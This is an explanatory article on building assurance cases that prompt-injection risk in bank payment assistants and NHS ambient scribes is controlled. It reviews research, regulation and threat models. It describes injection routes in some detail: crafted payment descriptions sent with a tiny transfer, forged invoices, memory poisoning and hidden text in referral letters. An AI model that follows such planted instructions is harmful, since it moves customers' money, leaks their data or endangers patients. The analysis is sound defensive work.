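# Assurance cases for prompt injection resistance in regulated AI deployments

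## What are assurance cases and prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases to persuade regulators that a nuclear plant or an air traffic control system is safe enough to run. Banks and other regulated organisations now use LLMs where a hijacked system could do real harm. They have to persuade a regulator or their own risk committee that attackers will not easily take over the system, and they can use an assurance case to try to do so.

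### Prompt injection

An LLM takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Everything the model should take into account has to go into that sequence: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and any emails, web pages or database records the software fetched to help with the answer.

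Older software can keep commands and data apart. The usual comparison is with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Attackers once typed SQL commands into web forms, and careless sites ran them. Programmers can now prevent this SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens prompt injection to SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, because in both cases instructions and data share one channel. David C agrees about the flaw but worries that the comparison leads web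 developers to expect a complete fix.

NIST divides prompt injection attacks by who carries them out. In direct prompt injection, the system's own user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants text in something the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve the candidate.

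Developers wrap each part of the sequence in a role label, such as "user" for the person asking or "tool" for material fetched from outside, and model makers train their models to give the roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly these labels affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the labels determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have identified it as tool output. Across four models, it instead gave the text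 a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than 20% of being tool output, because the models' internal representation of the role followed how the text sounded.

The same measure predicted real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make an LLM leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. Still, they fit the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

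Perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully solve the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can cause harm even when the model obeys no instruction in it. For example, a forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no command, but an assistant that pays from it sends the money to the forger.

### A two-cent transfer

Banks are unusually exposed to prompt injection because anyone who knows a customer's account number can write text into that customer's records. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such an attack at bunq, a Dutch digital bank with about 20 million customers. The attacker only has to send the victim €0.02 with crafted text in the description field. When the victim later asks the banking app's assistant for an overview of recent transactions,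 the software fetches the records, including the attacker's text, and passes them to the LLM. In the demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a phishing message posing as a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message is far more believable than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and can cite the customer's real transactions.

The assistant's guardrails, which are filters meant to catch malicious text, missed this text because it looked like an ordinary payment description when read on its own. Vissers and Van hamme report that bunq has since added mitigations and that the two companies together verified that these worked.

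All of this comes from Blue41, the security company that ran the test. Vissers and Van hamme work there, and it sells the kind of monitoring that their post recommends. Blue41 also hosts an undated version of the story that omits bunq's name and gives the transfer as €0.01 in one place and €0.02 in another. bunq does not appear to have published its own account. The basic route is still plausible, and Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) gives it some independent support. Its testers used payment references, together with an ordinary web flaw, to reach the assistant of their own, unnamed bank. The bank fixed the flaw in July 2026.

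In the bunq demonstration, the attack produced only a misleading answer, which the customer still had to fall for. But developers increasingly connect LLMs to tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as sending an email or changing a record. An agent is an LLM that works through a task by calling tools, with each tool's result going back into its sequence of tokens. In an article on the technology site The Stack, produced in partnership with Amazon's cloud business, bunq's machine learning lead says that the bank's assistant, Finn, can now "carry out actions in your name". The article does not mention Blue41's test.

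In an invented example, a bank's payments assistant reads a customer's transactions and invoices and can also send money. Planted text only has to steer the model into calling the payment tool; it doesn't have to fool the customer. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them, and David C calls the LLM an inherently confusable deputy.

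### Assurance cases

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, publishes the standard, which covers the most widely used way of drawing assurance cases. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when it concerns safety and a security case when it concerns security.

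The practice developed in safety regulation. According to Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs as Judges*, it has been used in certification for more than fifty years. The best-known British example followed the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and 1992 regulations made this compulsory. Earlier rules had largely prescribed equipment and procedures for inspectors to check. The new regulations required each operator to work out what could go wrong on its own platform and argue that it had the danger under control. Carmakers, railways and medical device makers also write such cases, and some certification standards in these industries call for them.

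The documents get long. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In plain prose an argument of that size is very hard to follow, and researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to make its skeleton visible. GSN is a graphical notation with six main elements:

- A goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false. The top goal is the claim that the whole case supports.
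- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals beneath it.
- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. It claims nothing by itself.
- A context sets the scope of a goal or strategy, or defines its terms.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. It applies to the whole of the argument below the point where the author attaches it.
- A justification gives the author's reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy.

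Two kinds of arrow connect them. A "supported by" arrow runs from a goal down towards its evidence. An "in context of" arrow ties a goal or strategy to its contexts, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

A fragment of a case for a metal press in a workshop might read as follows, with each line naming what it hangs from:

- Goal 1: The press is acceptably safe to operate in the workshop.
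- Strategy 1, under Goal 1: Argue over each hazard on the hazard list in turn.
- Assumption 1, attached to Strategy 1: The hazard list contains every credible hazard.
- Goal 2, under Strategy 1: No single component failure can make the press close on a hand.
- Solution 1, under Goal 2: Fault tree for the hazard "press closes on a hand".

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The full case would have a goal like Goal 2 for every hazard, a context that points to the hazard list, and perhaps a justification for arguing hazard by hazard.

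Even with this fragment, a reviewer can ask what happens when the guard switch and the brake fail together, since Goal 2 covers single failures. They can also ask who drew up the hazard list and whether those people ever watched the press in use. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate. The notation does let a reviewer point to the exact box or arrow in dispute.

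A developer who completes a checklist shows that certain measures are in place, but not why they are enough for this particular system. Whoever wrote the checklist decided beforehand that those measures would be enough for systems in general. A test report records how the system behaved on the inputs that the testers tried, and someone still has to argue that the results extend to the inputs that will turn up in use. In an assurance case, the test report becomes a solution, usually one of several, and the author must state the goal that it supports.

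The bunq test illustrates the difference. An auditor with a checklist could have asked whether the assistant had guardrails, and the truthful answer was yes. Vissers and Van hamme also show a filter catching a crude injection with high confidence, so a report on tests with crude injections might have looked excellent. To use either document in an assurance case, the author would have had to write a goal such as "the guardrails catch malicious text that resembles an ordinary payment description", and there was no evidence for it. An assurance case exposes this gap only if its author thinks of that goal.

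### Faults and attackers

Safety engineering mostly deals with faults that do not adapt. Suppose the engineers left a hazard off the list for the press, such as a sleeve that snags the guard and holds it open. Assumption 1 is then false and somebody may get hurt. But the omission does not make the sleeve snag more often, because nobody in the workshop is looking for gaps to exploit. Records of past failures are therefore good evidence about future ones, and a small omission usually carries a small risk.

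Prompt injection differs from random faults because an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that the defences miss. Suppose the invented payments assistant has a filter that stops 99% of malicious payment references. An attacker can send a hundred different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and at two cents a transfer all hundred cost €2. Real attempts are not independent, and this mostly helps the attacker, who can open an account at the same bank, send transfers to it, see how the assistant responds and build on whatever nearly worked. Once a text works, it may work on every customer. These trials do leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which may expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

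Test results provide only limited evidence that a system resists prompt injection. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find, and that any result applies only to the time of the test because new attacks keep appearing.

Security engineers have always faced opponents who adapt, and security cases are not new. But a security case for SQL injection can rely on parameterised queries, which block the whole class of attack however inventive the attacker is. No one has an equivalent defence inside an LLM, and David C doubts that anyone ever will. A case for the payments assistant therefore has to hold for payment references that nobody has written yet, including those that an attacker will write after studying the defences.

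## What should the case claim?

The wording of the top goal decides what evidence the bank has to find for its payments assistant, and whether such evidence can exist at all. "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague, because nobody could say what would make it false. More exact goals come in three forms:

- An absolute goal: the model never follows injected instructions.
- A rate goal: the attack success rate stays below a stated figure.
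- A harm goal: no injection by a stated attacker can cause a stated harm beyond a stated limit.

The absolute goal and the rate goal are claims about the model, or about the model and its filters. The harm goal is a claim about customers' money and data, and it can be true even if attackers fool the model every day.

### Can a model never follow injected instructions?

To support an absolute goal, the bank needs an argument that covers every text anyone could write, and tests cannot provide one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model across 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers do not choose attacks at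 random, so their success rate could be higher.

An argument from the model's design could cover every possible text, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will find such an argument for an LLM, and expects some risk to remain whatever the defences. He therefore warns buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of an LLM. A bank that accepts this view must allow for the possibility that its assurance case fails and the assistant loses its payment tool.

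OpenAI takes a similar view of its Atlas browser, in which an agent reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's search for new attacks on the browser. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes the company likening prompt injection to scams and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

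The cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case." Six months earlier, he and Barath Raghavan had made the less absolute claim that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026), which leaves open that such advances may come.

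A reader replied under the July post that the paper Schneier links to does not prove the claim and concerns jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its operator forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. Schneier does not name the paper. It is probably a proof by a NIST scientist, which a journal published in May 2026 and NIST publicised in June. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

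1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n.
3. Suppose the checker could verify that statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found the verified one, and output that prompt. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, so for large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

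The checker therefore cannot verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because the unverifiable truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt blocks all the forbidden ones without verifying anything about them. Such a filter is useless, but Vassilev's proof does not require the filter to be useful.

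The reader was also right about the subject, since Vassilev defines the problem as jailbreaking and considers attacks through the main prompt interface. But the difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection offers little reassurance about filters. A filter on payment references also has to sort strings into acceptable and unacceptable, which is harder because the same words can be fine from the customer and hostile from a stranger. Vassilev's conclusion is weakest for controls that never read the text. Vassilev counts approval workflows and other limits on actions among the guardrails, and told NIST that some prompt can potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure". But if the payment service refuses every transfer above €250, the wording of a prompt can't change that, because the rule checks only the amount.

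*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a proof about injection. It concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It assumes that the space of prompts is connected, that the wrapper is continuous (so similar prompts get similar rewrites), and that the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged. A prompt counts as safe if a score for the resulting misbehaviour is below a threshold. If the scores of a series of safe prompts climb towards the threshold, the wrapper changes none of them, so by continuity it cannot change the prompt they converge on, whose score is exactly at the threshold. If the score also rises steeply enough beyond that point, a region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The proof does not cover the bank's filter, because the filter can reject a prompt outright and the paper excludes such systems.

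Neither proof rules out every design, so a different architecture might still keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart, as the reader suggests. That possibility does not help the bank, because whoever makes a claim in an assurance case has to support it, and nobody can yet support a claim of "never" for an LLM.

Even if an absolute goal were true, customers would still be exposed. Simon Willison (2026), the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent unpacked an archive from the web and ran code that loads a standard software module. In the process, the computer loaded and ran a file that the attacker had put in the archive. A reader pointed out that the model had followed no malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack".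 The forged invoice with the wrong account number is the banking equivalent.

### What does a success rate measure?

A goal stated as an attack success rate allows for failure, and test results can directly support or undermine it, but it needs far more detail than a percentage. Reported rates for Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, differ widely. Anthropic tested Claude's browser extension against an internal attacker that combined techniques known to work, and measured a success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For coding agents, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

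The bank could not have calculated the success rate after a hundred attempts from the 4.7% rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance each time would give a more than 99% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The actual result was lower, which suggests that attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios but succeed within a few attempts in others. A goal stated as a rate therefore has to name the product, the safeguards, the attacker, the number of attempts and what counts as one success, and the tests have to match all of these.

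The tested attacks also have to resemble future attacks. Willison writes that Anthropic made bold claims for Claude Code's auto mode, which is meant to stop injection attacks. Rehberger reported that the archive attack worked against it 80% of the time.

An attack success rate does not measure damage. An assistant that misstates a balance in 1% of attacks has the same rate as one that empties the account in 1% of attacks. The rate also does not limit how often somebody tries. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence "reduces incidents; it does not bound them" if its failure probability keeps climbing with repeated attempts.

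### Limiting the harm

Most of the evidence for a harm goal concerns ordinary software. In June 2026 attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's account. The chatbot sent a verification code to that address and then let the attackers reset the password. In a post in the *June 2026 Archives* of the same blog, Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic but that the many others "cannot be blocked as a class". A harm goal for that chatbot might be that no conversation can give a stranger control of an account. Ordinary code that sent verification codes only to addresses already on file would have prevented this attack, however persuasive the attacker was.

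David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which do not depend on an LLM, and passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Once the payments assistant has read a stranger's payment reference, it could do only what the stranger could do to the customer's account, which is pay money in. Engineers can build this rule into the system, and reviewers can inspect it.

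But customers want the assistant to pay invoices, which contain text written by strangers. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks that must act on untrusted content as the deepest open problem for this approach. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action. Attackers can then try to fool the user, and people who see many approval requests stop reading them.

To support a harm goal, the bank would have to show that every payment passes through the code that enforces the limit, that the assistant cannot change the limit, and that any approval screen shows the true payee and amount. None of this requires the model to recognise an attack. But an author can make a harm goal true by assuming a weak attacker or setting a high limit, so a reviewer should start with the threat model. For example, a bank could truthfully claim that attackers who know nothing about its assistant will not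 steal more than €1 million from any one customer.

### What must the threat model fix?

Narisetty and colleagues remark that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents, but the threat model they use is the usual one in research on such defences. For the payments assistant, a threat model has to answer at least these questions:

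- Which channels can the attacker write to? Narisetty and colleagues trust the system prompt and, with a reservation, what the user types. They treat web pages, emails, files, tool results, other agents' output and saved memory as untrusted. The bank's list has to include payment references, payee names and invoices.
- What does the attacker know? Narisetty and colleagues assume full knowledge of the design and its defences. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, assume that attackers typically cannot see the exact internal security policies. The bank should assume that they can, since anyone who opens an account can learn much of the policy by trial and error.
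- How many attempts does the attacker get? Each transfer costs a little money and leaves a record, while emailed invoices cost nothing. The figure should be the most that the channels allow, unless the bank's own software enforces a lower one.
- What about text that the user pastes in? A customer may copy a fraudster's message into the chat, and the software will then treat the fraudster's words as the customer's. Every defence that depends on where text came from starts from a wrong label here.
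- What does the assistant remember? Siu and colleagues describe a malicious document that leaves a false note in an agent's memory, saying that a user has administrator rights, and the agent later acts on it. An invoice in March could likewise leave a note that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the money would go astray in May. Benchmarks typically reset an agent's context between tasks, so they miss this.
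- Do harms done by text alone count? A limit on payments does nothing about a misleading answer, and the bunq demonstration produced exactly that. The bank may leave such harms out of a claim, but it has to say so.

### One payment request under four properties

The bank still has to decide which harms to list, and the framework by Siu and colleagues helps it find them. They argue that whether an action is secure depends on its context, which includes the user's request, the steps so far, the agent's memory, the state of outside systems, which sources are authenticated, and who may access what. They define four properties. Suppose a customer types "pay the plumber's invoice", and the invoice is for €180.

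Task alignment requires that the assistant is allowed to pursue the request and that its steps so far, taken together, serve that request. Paying a plumber's invoice at the user's request meets this requirement, but the assistant drifts from the task if it goes on to buy the boiler insurance that the invoice advertises.

Action alignment applies the test to each step separately. Opening the invoice and sending €180 both serve the request, but opening the customer's mortgage file does not, even if the assistant has permission to read it and all its other steps concern the invoice.

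Source authorization depends on which text caused an action and whether an authenticated source wrote it. Suppose a logged-in customer asks an assistant to pay a plumber's invoice, and the assistant takes the money from the customer's savings account because the invoice contains an instruction to do so. The plumber, who has not logged in, has then made a choice that belongs to the customer.

Data isolation requires that every piece of information in an action be allowed to travel from its source to its destination. For example, a payment to a plumber may include the invoice number but not the customer's balance. A payment with the balance in its reference field therefore fails, even if the payee and amount are correct.

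Siu and colleagues combine the properties in one formula, with an exception for source authorization. Text from an unauthenticated source may cause an action if the action serves the task, since otherwise an agent could never follow a recipe from a website. But the formula already requires that the action serve the task, so the exception leaves the source condition with no effect. If A means that the action serves the task and S means that the source is authorized, "A and (S or A)" is logically the same as "A". Yet in their discussion, Siu and colleagues treat a recipe that chooses the user's payment card as a violation, even though the purchase serves the task. The line about the savings account is likewise a violation according to the discussion but secure according to the formula. A bank should follow the stricter discussion and require the customer to choose the payee, the amount and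 the account the money comes from.

"All four properties hold" would be a poor top goal. Checking the properties exactly would require what Siu and colleagues call oracle functions. These are idealised procedures that identify which text caused an action or judge whether the action serves the task. Real systems only approximate them, and tracing an LLM's action back to a particular text is an unsolved research problem. Siu and colleagues matched the properties to attacks in 87 papers, but they do not claim to have proved that the properties are sufficient. They also point out that individually harmless steps can do damage together.

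The properties are more useful for finding gaps in a list of harms. For example, considering data isolation reveals a leak that a limit on money would not prevent. An injected instruction could make the assistant send the attacker one cent with the customer's balance in the reference field.

### A top goal for the payments assistant

The bank needs a limit across all accounts as well as one per customer, because an injected text that takes €250 from each of 100,000 customers would take €25 million in total. Some attacks will still succeed within these limits. A forged invoice for €180 may well go through, and the bank has to be willing to bear that loss.

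The case needs a separate claim about misleading answers. This claim will probably have to be a rate goal, because no simple program can decide whether a sentence will deceive a customer.

With invented figures, which the bank would have to justify, the top goal and the elements attached to it could read:

- Goal 1: No prompt injection by the attacker in Context 2 can make the payments assistant in Context 1 exceed the limits in Context 3.
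- Context 1: The assistant is a named release, with a fixed model version, system prompt, set of tools and payment service settings, for personal current accounts.
- Context 2: The attacker can write any text that the assistant reads, including text that customers paste in and notes in its memory. The attacker knows the design and every defence, and can make as many attempts as the bank's channels allow.
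- Context 3: In any 24 hours, the assistant sends at most €250 per customer and €100,000 in total, not counting payments whose payee, account number and amount the customer has confirmed on a screen that the assistant cannot alter. The text fields of a payment contain no customer data except the payer's name and the invoice number. Harm from misleading answers, including answers that persuade a customer to confirm a payment, is outside Goal 1.
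- Assumption 1: The attacker does not control the customer's login, the confirmation screen or the payment service.

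## What do regulators ask for?

Among the main European and US regimes for health and finance, only the clinical safety standards of England's National Health Service (NHS) require an assurance case. The others, including those that apply to a bank writing a case for Goal 1, require an outcome, such as a system that is resilient to attack, and let the organisation decide how to demonstrate it. An assurance case can serve as documentation for them, but so can other files. None of the regimes, including the NHS standards, sets a tolerable level of risk from prompt injection, so they don't establish whether the limits in Context 3 are strict enough.

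### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A bank that builds an assistant and runs it under its own name counts as a provider. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does, what it produces or how well it works. A stranger who steers an assistant by writing instructions in a payment reference fits this description.

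The same paragraph requires defences, where appropriate, against AI-specific attacks: poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Prompt injection is not on this list or among the examples in the recital on cybersecurity (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Indirect injection probably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake. Direct injection is harder to place, because a logged-in customer is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

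Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they don't have to declare an attack success rate.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, but the Act contains no such thresholds. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) sets out the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and for prompt injection that probability depends on how much effort an attacker makes.

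The provider therefore sets the threshold and decides whether the system meets it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, without an outside body. The authorities can ask for the technical documentation later. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. An assurance case would suit this documentation well, because someone has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not prescribe the format.

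Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of €180 through a forged invoice probably wouldn't qualify, but a leak of customers' data might. Attackers could hijack the payments assistant every week, within the limits of Context 3, without causing an incident the bank must report under this article.

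These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the duties for these products where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so device makers may not know their exact duties until a year before the duties apply.

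The payments assistant is probably not a high-risk system. Annex III includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that pays their invoices. If the bank let the assistant decide on overdrafts, Articles 9, 15 and 73 would apply to it.

### European standards

Providers can follow a harmonised standard to get a more definite idea of what "appropriate" requires. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on the AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which was still a draft in November 2025. That month, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

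ETSI, another European standards body, moved faster, publishing a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and making it a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets a deadline of 30 September 2026 for national standards bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It builds partly on the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity. According to Wired-Gov, the government plans to align the code with the ETSI standard. EN 304 223 does not replace the harmonised standard. It mentions the AI Act mainly to explain who counts as a provider or deployer, and has no annex matching its provisions to the Act's requirements.

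The introduction to EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. None of the numbered provisions mentions it, but several apply to it. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and the definition of an adversarial attack covers any specially crafted input that leads a model to an unintended outcome. They must also give the system only the permissions it needs to function, and assess the risk of each. For the payments assistant, the provision on permissions is more useful because a reviewer can check them, for example by asking why an assistant that pays invoices should also be able to change a customer's address.

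A later provision says that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls, so "withstand" cannot mean that attacks never succeed. Operators choose controls based on cost and their tolerance for risk. Developers must tell the operator about any threat they identify but cannot resolve, and the operator must tell the users. Read literally, this would require the bank to warn customers that a stranger's payment reference might influence the assistant. Customers could do little about it, since anyone with their account number can send them a payment.

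ETSI requires security testing before release and again before deployment, but only recommends using independent testers. It sets no minimum strength for the attacks and no maximum rate at which they may succeed. A bank could meet every provision by testing only crude injections, like those the filter caught at bunq.

### Health

The NHS has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that deploy them. Both date from 2009. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018.

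Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and records in a hazard log how the product could harm a patient. It then adds controls and argues in a clinical safety case report that the remaining risk is acceptable. The deploying organisation does the same under DCB0160 for its own wards and staff. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), by a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains that the manufacturer must give its report to the deploying organisation, including any controls that organisation has to carry out. An NHS hospital can therefore read and challenge the manufacturer's argument. Manufacturers that follow only ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, have to disclose the residual risks but not the file behind them.

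The standards have less legal force than some NHS England guidance suggests. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that DCB0129 is "legally required". The review page states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since changed this duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use the new powers only for future versions. For now, the pressure on suppliers comes largely from their customers, who check compliance before they deploy a product.

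NHS England applies both standards to ambient scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it, and use an LLM to draft the clinical note or a letter. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to write a DCB0160 safety case, keep a hazard log, and obtain the supplier's DCB0129 documents.

The guidance also names indirect prompt injection in its section on data and cybersecurity, but only as a way to extract personal data. The safety section covers inaccurate notes, missing information and clinicians who trust the output too much, and doesn't mention attackers. But some scribes also read material from the patient's record, some of which a stranger may have written. Digital Health's *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* uses a referral letter to show how injection can endanger patients. Hidden text in such a letter might make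 the scribe leave an allergy out of its summary.

A safety officer who follows the guidance closely could therefore treat injection as a privacy problem and leave the missing allergy out of the hazard log. The safety case would look complete but, like the one for the metal press, would omit a hazard. The main remaining control would be the clinician, who has to approve the note and may not notice that the allergy is missing.

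Outside review may not catch the gap either. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Much therefore depends on the hospital's own safety officer. When NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards in 2025, every group supported keeping them mandatory and identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants also said the means of enforcing compliance were insufficient. The public consultation that followed closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England has also promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes, which could add prompt injection to the list of clinical hazards.

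In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the cybersecurity of medical devices before they reach the market. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components, and to maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a threat model, a security risk assessment and penetration tests. The guidance does not require manufacturers to arrange this material as an assurance case.

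The FDA tells manufacturers to assess how exploitable a weakness is instead of estimating the probability of an attack from past data. This suits prompt injection better than the AI Act's definition of risk does. The manufacturer of a scribe would assess what an attacker needs to plant text in a record, and a referral letter may be enough. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists threats such as data poisoning and model evasion, but not prompt injection.

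### Finance

European payment law comes closest to specifying how much loss is tolerable. For online payments, a bank must normally authenticate the customer with a code tied to the exact amount and payee, and show the customer both. The confirmation screen in Context 3 does this. But Context 3 also lets the assistant send up to €250 a day without confirmation, and an EU bank would need an exemption to allow that.

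One exemption in Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers transfers that a bank's monitoring rates as low-risk. The bank can use it for transfers of up to €250 only if fraud makes up no more than 0.01% of the value of its remote credit transfers. A bank that handles €1 billion of these in a quarter could lose up to €100,000 to fraud and still qualify. Because the rate covers all types of fraud across the bank, a weakness in a new assistant with few users would barely change it. The rate is still a useful benchmark for a risk committee that has to justify the figures in Context 3.

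The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage and test their IT. Banks must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. If a test covers the payments assistant, the testers can study its defences and revise their attacks. But DORA does not mention prompt injection, and testers who concentrate on the bank's network may never send the assistant a payment reference. DORA also lets each bank set its own tolerance for IT risk.

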